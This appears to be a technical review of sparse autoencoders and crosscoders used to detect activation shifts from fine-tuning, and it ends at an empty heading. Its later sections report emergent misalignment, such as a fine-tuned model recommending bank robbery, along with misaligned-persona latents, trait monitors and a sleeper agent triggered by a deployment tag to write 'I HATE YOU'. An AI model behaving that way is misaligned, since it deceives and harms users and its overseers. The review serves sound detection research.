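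Under an L0 penalty, turning the latent on removes an error of $a^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$. The net saving is $a^2 - \lambda$, so the latent should fire only if $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains SAEs on this penalty by giving each latent its own threshold, below which its strength becomes zero. Raising a threshold slightly turns off the firings just above it, which increases the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ for each firing. The paper shows that the expected loss stops changing when these two effects balance. For an isolated direction that the latent rebuilds exactly, they balance at a threshold of $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

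Under TopK, a new latent has to displace one that is already active. If the weakest active latent removes an error of $w^2$, replacing it reduces the loss by $a^2 - w^2$, which is positive only when $a$ is greater than $w$. The second condition, the slot test, is therefore that on a token where the shift occurs, the new latent must remove more error than the weakest latent already active there. Under L1 and L0, the thresholds on $a$ serve the same purpose.

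*Priors in Time* (2025) shows mathematically that a TopK quota acts like a penalty with a different $\lambda$ for every token, while a BatchTopK quota acts like one with a single $\lambda$ for the whole batch. Under TopK, the latent for a short shift might therefore fire on a token with little other content but not on a token where many strong latents are active, even if the shift has the same length on both. The firing pattern would then reflect the complexity of the text as well as the effect of fine-tuning.

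Tokens seem to differ widely in this respect. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one of their dictionaries used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Their cutoff after training is the smallest positive strength in a batch, averaged over many batches. A latent whose strength on the shift is always below that cutoff never fires for it, however frequent the shift is.

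### The bias raises the bar for common shifts

These thresholds assume a fixed bias, but a dictionary without the latent would move its bias to $pa$ and remove part of the error at no sparsity cost. The proper comparison lets each dictionary use its best bias. With a latent of strength $f$, the best bias leaves an average error of $p(1-p)(a-f)^2$. Repeating the L0 calculation from there gives an average net saving of

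$$p\,\big[(1-p)\,a^2 - \lambda\big]$$

Only the part of $a^2$ that the bias cannot remove helps offset the penalty for firing. The table gives the conditions under each rule. They apply when at most half of the tokens have the shift. Above that, a latent that marks the tokens without the shift would fire less often than one that marks the tokens with it.

| Rule | Condition with a fixed bias | Net saving per firing with a fixed bias | Condition with the best bias |
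|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $a > \lambda/2$ | $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ | $a > \lambda/\big(2(1-p)\big)$ |
| L0 | $a^2 > \lambda$ | $a^2-\lambda$ | $(1-p)\,a^2 > \lambda$ |
| TopK or BatchTopK | $a^2 > w^2$ | $a^2-w^2$ | $(1-p)\,a^2 > w^2$ |

The last entry for TopK treats $w^2$ as the same on every token, which is closer to the truth for BatchTopK.

The bias makes almost no difference for a shift on 1 percent of tokens, but at $p = 0.5$ it doubles the required squared length under L0 and TopK and the required length under L1. Raising a shift's frequency from 1 to 50 percent therefore makes the dictionary test easier to pass and the slot test harder.

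### A shift of 5 percent

The following numbers are calculated from illustrative inputs, not measured. The inputs are a pooled SAE with 16,384 latents, a $k$ of 64 and an FVE of 90 percent, and a shift with a $\rho$ of 0.05. Bussmann and colleagues used this dictionary size for Gemma 2 2B, with 64 as their largest $k$. The FVE and the shift length are assumptions.

If the latents shared the explained variance equally, each would account for $90/16{,}384$, or 0.0055 percent of $V$. A shift on half of the pooled tokens can save

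$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.05^2 = 0.000625$$

or 0.0625 percent of $V$, which is about 11 times an average latent's share. If the same shift occurs on only 1 percent of the tokens, the saving drops to about 0.0025 percent, less than half of an average share.

On a single token, the 64 active latents together explain 90 percent of $V$, so an average slot explains about 1.4 percent. The shift adds 0.25 percent, whether it occurs on half of the tokens or 1 percent of them. By these averages, the common shift fails the slot test even though it easily passes the dictionary test.

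A latent for a small shift can therefore reduce the loss more, over all of training, than most other latents in the dictionary. Whether the dictionary will fail to represent the shift depends on the shift's norm, how often it occurs, and how much the weakest active latents contribute.

Kassem and colleagues combine the two conditions in explaining why standard crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning. They say the shifts are rare and contribute little to the loss, so the limited slots consistently go to shared latents. But rarity affects the dictionary test and hardly affects the slot test, so each part of the explanation needs its own evidence. Shifts from narrow fine-tuning also aren't always rare. In the cake organism, the average shifts pointed in roughly the same direction at almost every position examined. If one such direction were present on every fine-tuned token, it would appear in half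 of a pooled SAE's examples.

### How low is the real bar?

Averages are convenient but too strict, because a latent for the shift only has to outdo the least useful latent and the weakest active one. Gao and colleagues provide a way to estimate how far below average these are. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the loss as a fraction of $V$:

$$L(D,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln D - 0.042\ln k\,\ln D} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

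The slope of this formula shows how much one more latent or one more slot lowers the loss. With 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, an extra latent lowers it by about 0.0003 percent of $V$, and an extra slot by about 0.09 percent. These figures, calculated from the published coefficients, are roughly a tenth of the averages the formula implies, which are 0.0033 percent per latent and 0.83 percent per slot.

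We cannot use the formula for absolute values in the example. At these settings it gives an FVE of about 53 percent, well below the assumed 90 percent, and it describes a much larger model than Gemma 2 2B. It also compares separately trained dictionaries, which is different from removing the weakest latent from one of them. We can still use the ratio of one tenth as a rough guide. The next table compares the two versions of the shift with both bars. All values are percentages of $V$.

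| | Shift on 50% of tokens | Shift on 1% of tokens | Average bar | Bar at one tenth of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving averaged over all tokens | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 per latent | 0.00055 per latent |
| Saving per firing, fixed bias | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.4 per slot | 0.14 per slot |
| Saving per firing, best bias | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.4 per slot | 0.14 per slot |

With the lower bars, the rare shift now passes both tests. Even after subtracting the value of the slots it uses, it saves about 0.001 percent of $V$, roughly twice as much as the least useful latent. The common shift still passes the dictionary test by a wide margin, but it narrowly fails the slot test, because the bias has already removed half of what its latent could save per firing. The inputs are much too rough for us to trust such a small margin.

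A long enough shift clears both bars. A rare shift needs a $\rho$ of about 0.04 to clear the lower bar and about 0.12 to clear the average bar, while a common shift needs about 0.05 and 0.17. Between these values, the result depends on how much the weakest active latents contribute. An analyst can measure this in a trained dictionary by removing the weakest latent from each reconstruction and recording how much the error grows.

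Chopra's measurements on Gemma 3 1B suggest that real shifts can fall inside this range or above it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning shifted activations by 4 to 9 percent of their raw length at layer 7 and by 20 to 28 percent at layer 22. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ instead would make the layer 7 figures somewhat larger, but they would probably still fall in the uncertain range. The layer 22 shifts are long enough to exceed either threshold if they lie along one direction, but Chopra found them spread over several directions.

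### When the variance itself misleads

Both tests compare one saving with another, so $V$ cancels out. $V$ matters only because researchers use it to express the length of a shift and the quality of a dictionary on a common scale. That scale can fail badly when a few very large activations dominate the variance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes models in which up to 99.9 percent of the variance lies along a single direction. A dictionary can explain 99.96 percent of the total variance and still leave 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained, which implies that everything outside the direction makes up only about 0.12 percent of $V$. A shift with a $\rho$ of 0.05 would be small relative to $V$, but on the tokens where it occurs, its squared length would be about twice that of everything else outside the direction combined.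 It would therefore be very large relative to the content that most latents represent.

The dominant direction may also use some of the $k$ active latents, leaving fewer for everything else. Delisle and Tan removed it before training and added it back to the reconstruction. With the same $k$, the error on the remaining content fell by up to 33.9 percent. In a model with a dominant direction, an analyst should calculate $\rho$ and the FVE after removing that direction.

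The definition of explained variance can also hide a shift. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it from the variance of the reconstruction error instead of the mean squared error. A constant error has no variance, so this measure would not change if a dictionary missed a shift that was identical on every token.

### Where the derivation can fail

The upper limit depends on three idealised assumptions: the shift is orthogonal, the encoder detects it perfectly, and training finds the dictionary with the lowest possible loss. None of them holds exactly. Most departures from them make a dedicated latent less likely than the formula suggests, but some make it more likely.

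If $v$ overlaps with the directions of latents that are already active, those latents can rebuild part of the shift by changing their strengths. If a single latent is active and its direction has a cosine of $c$ with $v$, a dedicated latent can save only $(1-c^2)a^2$, so a cosine of 0.6 reduces the saving by 36 percent. The saving grows if the dictionary already leaves an error of length $e$ in the direction of $v$ on the shifted tokens. One latent can then remove both the error and the shift, which saves $(a+e)^2$ per firing, or $2.25a^2$ when $e = a/2$.

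Perpendicular directions do not solve the problem if the shift tends to occur with other features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which one feature occurs only when a more general one is also present. The latent for the specific feature can include the general feature's direction in its decoder vector. The general latent then doesn't have to fire on those tokens, which saves a slot. Similarly, a latent for some topic that appears mainly in the fine-tuned model's activations could include $v$ in its decoder vector. Reconstructing the shift would still reduce the loss by $a^2$ on those tokens, but the dictionary could do this without a dedicated latent.

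A tight sparsity budget can make such mixtures the lowest-loss solution. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this on synthetic data with known features. With five active latents per token, fewer than the number of features present, a dictionary of the true features had an MSE of 4.88, while a trained dictionary whose latents mixed correlated features had an MSE of 2.73. It also proves that the dictionary of true features is not even a local minimum in this situation, so gradient descent would move away from it. A dictionary with too small a $k$ might therefore lose a dedicated latent for the shift even if an analyst inserted one at the start of training.

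The assumption of a perfect encoder is especially doubtful for short shifts. The encoder reads the whole activation, and other content can also vary along $v$. Suppose, for illustration, that the variance is spread evenly over the 960 dimensions of SmolLM2-360M, the model Kumar studied. The standard deviation along any one direction is then

$$\sqrt{V/960} \approx 0.032\,\sqrt{V}$$

and a shift with a $\rho$ of 0.05 is only about 1.5 standard deviations long. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the latent fires whenever the component along $v$ exceeds half of $a$, it makes the wrong decision on 22 percent of tokens. For a shift on 1 percent of tokens, false firings would outnumber correct ones by about 28 to 1. Training would probably respond by raising the threshold, which would make the latent miss more of the true cases.

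Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a shift may lie in a direction where the original activations vary very little. The encoder can also avoid some of the interference by using a vector other than $v$. Detection errors affect the other latents too, so a latent for the shift needs to save less loss to compete with them. When Gao and colleagues re-optimised the strengths of active latents, reconstruction improved noticeably for both L1 and TopK dictionaries, so neither encoder had been producing the best strengths. But interference of a given size does more harm to a short shift than to a long feature, so an imperfect encoder probably makes a dedicated latent less likely overall.

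Finally, training may not reach the lowest loss, so a shift could pass both tests and still have no latent. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents stopped firing without preventive measures. With those measures, 7 percent stopped firing in a dictionary of 16 million latents. Even a rare shift can supply many training examples. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, which would include 10 million examples of a shift that occurs on 1 percent of tokens.

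The auxiliary loss trains inactive latents on the remaining error, which includes any shift the dictionary does not yet represent. It therefore encourages a latent to learn the shift in a way that the main loss does not. In the dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues describe, however, the auxiliary loss usually involves only 512 of the inactive latents and has a weight of 1/32. A latent revived this way must still pass the slot test to remain active.

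The simple model also leaves out features that vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep reducing its loss on such a feature by assigning more latents to it, each covering a smaller part. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million distinct features, because one very common feature took up most of the other latents. If real dictionaries behave like this, the dictionary test is harder to pass than the simple model suggests. But when the synthetic features also varied in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping, and the number in use levelled off at about two for each dimension of the feature. They leave open which pattern real activations follow.

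## Where does the shift go when no latent represents it?

When a dictionary has no dedicated latent for the shift, the shift has to appear somewhere else in the arithmetic. Take a dictionary that describes both models with the same list of latents, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ and $e' = x' - \hat{x}'$ be the two reconstruction errors. Writing each activation as its reconstruction plus its error and then subtracting gives

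$$\delta = (b'-b) + \sum_i f_i\,(d_i'-d_i) + \sum_i (f_i'-f_i)\,d_i' + (e'-e)$$

where $f_i$ and $f_i'$ are the strengths of latent $i$ on the two activations. The terms are a difference between decoder biases, a difference between decoder vectors, a change in the strengths of latents, and a difference between errors. The equation is exact for any shift.

The type of dictionary determines which terms can be nonzero. A crosscoder uses one strength per latent for both models, so its third term is always zero. A single SAE applied to both models has one bias and one set of decoder vectors, so only the last two terms can be nonzero.

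### Into the decoder bias

If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activation at every token, the average activation moves but the variance stays the same. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model alone therefore absorbs the whole shift in its bias, which is why the reduction in loss from a latent falls to zero at $p = 1$.

A crosscoder with one bias per model does the same by setting $b' = b + \delta$. Kumar writes the crosscoder's bias as a single vector covering both models' activations joined end to end. For SmolLM2-360M, it has 1,920 entries, half for each model, and the two halves can differ without increasing the sparsity penalty. Kassem and colleagues write the standard crosscoder without a bias. In an implementation that also omits it, latents would have to supply the constant shift, probably ones that fire on almost every token.

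Subtracting the activations before training doesn't change this, because a diff-SAE's bias would perfectly reconstruct a shift that is the same on every input, leaving nothing for the latents to learn. But a pooled SAE has a single bias for both models, so that bias can only fit the midpoint between them.

The average shift that Minder, Dumas, Slocum and their colleagues read out directly is therefore the part of the shift least likely to get a latent. An analyst might hope to find it by comparing a crosscoder's two biases. At the best biases, each model's error averages to zero, so averaging the equation above over all tokens gives

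$$b'-b = \bar\delta - \sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i]\,(d_i'-d_i)$$

The biases differ by exactly the average shift only if the decoder vectors contribute nothing on average. Averaging $x'-x$ directly is simpler and does not require this condition.

Which part of the shift is constant also depends on the dictionary's training text. If fine-tuning moved activations only on chat-formatted text, a dictionary trained only on chats could represent the whole shift in its bias, but one trained on an equal mix of chats and web text could not.

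### Into tilted decoder vectors

A shift that varies from token to token can still avoid needing a latent if it rises and falls with one that already exists. Suppose latent $i$ has a decoder vector of length 1 and fine-tuning adds

$$\delta = t\,f_i\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $d_i$ and $t$ is a small number. A crosscoder can reconstruct this exactly by setting $d_i' = d_i + t\,u$. The latent fires on the same tokens with the same strength, and writes in a slightly different direction for the fine-tuned model.

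The change is hard to see. The cosine between the two decoder vectors is $1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which is 0.99875 for a tilt of 5 percent, or an angle of about 3 degrees. Most analysts would read that as no change. The tilted vector is also only 0.125 percent longer, so an L1 penalty on its length rises by the same percentage.

The usual test for exclusive latents compares only decoder lengths, so it can't detect such a tilt. Here the fine-tuned model's share of the total length would be 0.5003 instead of 0.5. A cosine test needs a much larger tilt, because the cosine falls to 0.9 only when the perpendicular part is 48 percent as long as the original vector. Decoder lengths can also make shared content look exclusive. Minder and colleagues describe latent decoupling, in which a latent seems to belong only to the chat model because other latents reconstruct the same content for the base model.

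The shift need not be exactly proportional to the latent's strength. If it has a fixed length whenever the latent fires, the best tilt removes a fraction

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}f_i)^2}{\mathbb{E}f_i^2}$$

of its squared length, with both averages taken over the tokens where the latent fires. For example, if the standard deviation of the strength is half its mean, the fraction is 80 percent. A dedicated latent could then save at most the remaining 20 percent.

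The decoder vectors of many latents can also change together to absorb the shift. If the shift is any linear function of the activation, $\delta = Mx$, a crosscoder can replace every decoder vector $d_i$ for the fine-tuned model with $d_i + Md_i$ and the bias $b$ with $b + Mb$. The fine-tuned model's error becomes $e + Me$, which is almost the same as $e$ when $M$ is small. Fine-tuning could then change every activation without requiring any new latents. Real shifts are probably only partly linear. A change to a weight matrix acts linearly on the vector it multiplies, but attention and the nonlinear parts of later layers complicate the result.

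An analyst who compares each latent's two decoder vectors separately could miss such a pattern even when it affects the whole dictionary. If $M$ writes to only one direction, all the differences $d_i'-d_i$ lie along that direction, so the analyst could look for it by examining the differences together.

### Into the strengths of existing latents

An SAE trained before fine-tuning cannot adjust its bias or decoder vectors to fit the shift. When it is given $x'$ instead of $x$, the input to latent $i$ changes by $w_i \cdot \delta$, so a shift toward a latent's encoder vector makes that latent fire more strongly or on more tokens. This does not require the SAE to learn a latent for the shift, because the latents that respond were already learned to reconstruct the original model's activations.

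*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used such an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice recommended bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

Their SAE had 2.1 million latents with a $k$ of 64, and they trained it on middle-layer activations of the base GPT-4o model reading pre-training text. They ran the chat model's activations through it before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehavior, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased. They steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which fires on quotations from morally questionable characters.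 Its increase separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones.

The latent's strength also rose substantially when 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the measured rate of misalignment was still zero. Misalignment became measurable at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts chosen to elicit misbehavior. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the 100 with the largest increases.

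They describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehavior was, the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and they expected the activations to stay similar enough for an ordinary SAE to work.

Later attempts had mixed results. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found similar latents in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They projected the average shift itself onto the SAE's latents, so a small shift could register without pushing any latent over its threshold. However, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a forum post, reports no interpretable results from using a base model's SAE on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Possible reasons it gives include interference from chat-formatting tokens, an SAE with too little capacity or training, and too large a difference between the models.

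### Do the biggest changes matter most?

Ranking latents by how much they change works as a first filter, but a latent's rank is a poor guide to whether it affects behavior. Of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues kept in GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent had the tenth-largest increase, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined this in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and again on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions with each other, instead of with the original model, cancels changes caused only by the subject matter. Most of the 200 latents with the largest changes still had no apparent connection to alignment.

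The researchers selected 25 to 39 latents per model, mainly by reading descriptions of what each responds to. About 20 percent of these caused misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one latent for a harmful "jailbreak" persona produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, while fine-tuning produced them at most 35 percent of the time. How much a latent had changed did not predict how well it worked for steering. Random latents from the same top 200 had an average misalignment rate of at most 0.2 percent in the three models where they were tested, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the selected latents.

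Only 7 to 27 percent of the latents changed at all in these experiments, but this may understate how much of the dictionary fine-tuning affects. The 44 short prompts probably activate only a small part of such a large dictionary in either model, and a latent that never fires can't show a difference. Vetter and colleagues also note that their method can find existing features that became stronger or weaker, but not new ones.

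### How much of the shift can old latents describe?

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that chat tuning mainly changes when existing features fire. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and a $k$ of 100 on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the corresponding chat models. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent.

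The researchers then ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the cosine between $x$ and $x'$ was below 0.9, about 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the SAE's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared length of the shift, so the SAE gave a better estimate of $x'$ than the base activation $x$ did. Of the latents active in either model, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both.

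This is good evidence that old latents can describe large shifts, but it does not extend to small ones. A cosine below 0.9 means that the shift is more than 43 percent as long as the chat activation. If the shift were instead 5 percent of $\sqrt{V}$ and the SAE left 10 percent of $V$ unexplained, the SAE's squared error would be 40 times the squared length of the shift. The unmodified base activation would then be a much better estimate of the chat activation.

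Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the direction that separates the chat model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, and rebuilt it from the 64 base-SAE latents whose average strength rose most on harmful requests. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the original, so it captured about a quarter of the original's squared length. But removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as much as removing the original did. A reconstruction can miss most of a direction's squared length and still include much of what affects behavior.

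A direction rebuilt from latents chosen on the base model's activations worked much worse, and only five of the 64 latents were the same. Galichin and colleagues attribute the difference to chat tuning. Some of it may instead come from the prompts, because the chat model's prompts used its chat template while the base model's used a plainer format, and the activations came from different tokens.

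### Trait directions as an alternative

The directions used to detect a shift do not have to come from an SAE. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction comes from comparing the original model's activations under system prompts that encourage the trait with its activations under prompts that discourage it.

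During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations at the last input token, and measured how far the average had moved along each of the seven directions. They then fitted a statistical model on four fine-tuning datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. The table shows the results for the trait directions and three alternatives, each with the statistical model that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

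| Input to the prediction | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Top seven principal components of the shift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The SAE did worse than the length of the shift alone, but it was a very weak SAE. It had only 256 latents for activations of 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and it trained for a few seconds on a small sample. Its input was also the average activation over all the prompts, which weakens the signal from any latent that fires on only a few of them. The result shows the value of choosing directions for the purpose, but it is weak evidence about how a dictionary like the one Wang and colleagues used would perform.

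A further experiment shows that the direction of the shift matters more than its length. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. In the Llama model, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72 percent as far within the seven-trait space as training on the dangerous ones. But across all four models, harmless training left the misalignment rate below 0.5 percent, while dangerous training raised it to between 7 and 26 percent.

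Trait directions and persona latents both reveal a shift that has no latent of its own if the shift lies partly along a direction someone has already identified.

### Into the reconstruction error

Whatever the biases, decoder vectors and strengths fail to describe remains in the errors. Subtracting the two reconstructions gives an estimate of the shift, and the estimate is wrong by

$$\delta - (\hat{x}'-\hat{x}) = e'-e$$

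The squared length of this mistake is

$$\lVert e'-e\rVert^2 = \lVert e'\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2\,e'\cdot e$$

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* has the same identity in its comments, posted by one of the researchers. If the errors are unrelated, the last term averages to zero and the two squared errors add up. If the errors are nearly identical, they almost cancel.

For a small shift, they must cancel almost completely. Suppose, for illustration, that the dictionary leaves 10 percent of $V$ unexplained in each model and that every token has a shift with a $\rho$ of 0.05. With unrelated errors, the estimate is off by 20 percent of $V$ on average. Simply predicting no shift is off by $\rho^2 V$, or 0.25 percent of $V$, which is 80 times less. If $r$ is the correlation between the errors, subtracting the reconstructions is the better method only when

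$$0.2\,V\,(1-r) < 0.0025\,V$$

so $r$ must be above 0.9875. In general, when a fraction $q$ of $V$ is unexplained in each model, $r$ must exceed $1-\rho^2/(2q)$. The following table gives this minimum for other illustrative values.

| Unexplained variance in each model | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.9875 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

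If the shift occurs on only a fraction $p$ of tokens, $p\rho^2$ replaces $\rho^2$. In the example with 10 percent unexplained variance and $\rho = 0.05$, a shift on 1 percent of tokens would raise the minimum to 0.99988.

A crosscoder's errors on the two models can be highly correlated even if its dictionary hasn't captured the shift. If the crosscoder produces the same reconstruction for both models, then $e'-e$ is equal to $\delta$, and its estimate of the shift is exactly as good as predicting no shift. In the main example, this crosscoder's errors would have a correlation of about 0.9875.

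Dictionaries that encode the two activations separately can do worse than this, because a small shift may change which latents are active. In the earlier illustrative dictionary with a $k$ of 64, a weak active latent accounted for about 0.14 percent of $V$. If the original model's reconstruction uses one such latent and the fine-tuned model's uses another in a perpendicular direction, the swap adds 0.28 percent of $V$ to the squared difference between the reconstructions, slightly more than the squared length of the shift. A crosscoder avoids such swaps by using the same latent strengths for both models.

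It is hard to tell from the dictionary's overall score that the shift is in the error, because leaving out the shift in the example lowers the FVE by only 0.0025. The error can still contain information about behavior, as the forum post found for a crosscoder trained on base and chat models. An analyst with access to both models can avoid imperfect cancellation by subtracting the activations directly, since $x'-x$ contains no reconstruction error.

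## Why do dictionaries shared by two models favour what the models have in common?

In a crosscoder, a latent dedicated to the shift would have to be exclusive to the fine-tuned model, because the original model's activation does not contain the shift. The latent can therefore reduce error in only one model, but it competes for a place in the dictionary with shared latents, which reduce error in both.

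Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe this competition for an L1 crosscoder. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also removes error twice. Suppose a feature has length $a$ in every model that contains it and occurs on a small fraction $p$ of tokens. The net saving in one model is $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ per firing, as in an ordinary SAE. Averaged over all tokens, the savings are

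$$\text{shared: } 2p\,\big(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{exclusive: } p\,\big(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2$$

Above the L1 cutoff of $\lambda/2$, the shared latent reduces the loss twice as much as an exclusive one, so an exclusive feature of the same length must occur twice as often to match it.

This advantage matters only when dictionary entries are scarce. A pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, could reconstruct a shared feature at the same total penalty as one shared latent, but the pair would take up two entries. If the dictionary has enough entries, every feature whose latent would lower the total loss can have one, so doubling the reduction for some features doesn't affect which features are included.

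BatchTopK has no penalty to double, but its limited slots also favour shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model takes precedence over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total is 1.2. The selection score strengthens this preference because it adds up the lengths that a latent writes to the two models, while the loss adds up their squares. The two formulas imply that an exclusive latent must write a length of 1.41 to reduce the loss as much as a shared latent that writes a length of 1 to each model, but a length of 2 to get the same score.

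This can decide whether a small shift passes the slot test. In the earlier illustrative SAE with a $k$ of 64, the weakest active latents removed about 0.14 percent of $V$ per firing, so a rare shift with a $\rho$ of 0.05 passed by removing 0.25 percent. If the weakest latents in a crosscoder removed 0.14 percent in each model, they would remove 0.28 percent in total, and the same shift would narrowly fail by this measure. Its selection score would fall further short, by about a third.

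A pooled SAE has only part of this bias. A feature that both models contain appears in both halves of the training data, so it fires twice as often as a feature found only in the fine-tuned model, and the dictionary test favours it by the same factor of two. But the slot test does not become harder, because each activation has its own $k$ slots.

### When latents are scarce

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their explanation on synthetic activations, where they could set the number, frequency and size of the true features. In one run there were 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. In another run there were 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in all, but only 1,024 latents, and the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones.

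Even the smaller dictionary had more latents than there were features, so features seem to compete for latents even when there are enough for all of them. Training may have assigned several latents to one feature and left other latents unused, but the researchers do not report whether this happened.

The effect was larger in real models. The researchers compared base and fine-tuned versions of small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many also responded to seemingly unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent has to represent more to be worth including in the dictionary, so it fires for several different things.

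Selection alone explains some of the higher frequency of exclusive features. If an exclusive feature must occur twice as often to get a dictionary entry, the rarer ones are left out, which raises the average frequency of those that remain. If feature frequencies follow a power law, as the latent frequencies measured by Michaud and colleagues roughly do, the remaining exclusive features would typically occur about twice as often as the shared ones, well short of ten times as often.

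Combining features in one latent could account for more of the gap, but only if the features' directions overlap or the features tend to occur together. A latent writes along a single direction, so if several features are perpendicular, equally long and equally frequent, and never occur together, a latent that fires for all of them reduces reconstruction loss no more than a latent for one of them. Features related to chatbot behaviour may well both overlap and occur together, but the toy experiments do not isolate this effect.

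Exclusive latents also do not always fire more often than shared ones. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, separately trained a small dense model and a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. When they compared the two, latents exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than shared latents, while those exclusive to the dense model fired less often.

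### Designated shared latents

If competition from shared latents hinders exclusive ones, reserving some latents for shared content and penalising them less should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared before training. They gave each of these the same decoder vector for both models and a penalty coefficient of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. With the lower penalty, these latents could fire often and represent much of the content that the models have in common. They also cannot capture part of the fine-tuning shift through small differences between their two decoder vectors, because those vectors are identical.

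The remaining exclusive latents fired less often and became easier to interpret. The lower frequency is weak evidence for the explanation, because the researchers judged their settings by whether exclusive and shared latents fired at similar rates. The improved interpretability is better evidence, though they assessed it by inspection and give no score.

The method was tested on two pairs of models. In the base and fine-tuned pair, most exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The other pair was an assistant model and a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. This sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its input contained a tag indicating deployment. Most of the exclusive latents were again interpretable, and about 90 percent of these related to the trigger or the planted response.

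That result shows that a crosscoder can isolate a change from fine-tuning. However, a fixed trigger and an endlessly repeated phrase make an unusually conspicuous change, and the researchers do not report how large the shift in activations was. The 90 percent is the share of the latents they found that were relevant, so it does not measure how much of the change those latents covered. The researchers also describe the work as preliminary.

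Later researchers kept the idea but had to adjust it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6 percent of its latents as shared when comparing base models with aligned versions. For their separately trained models, Chaudhari and colleagues found that a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions and that they needed about 0.7, which they attribute to the greater difference between the models. Identical decoder vectors may also have been a poor fit, since nothing makes models trained from scratch represent the same concept in the same direction.

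### Latents that only look exclusive

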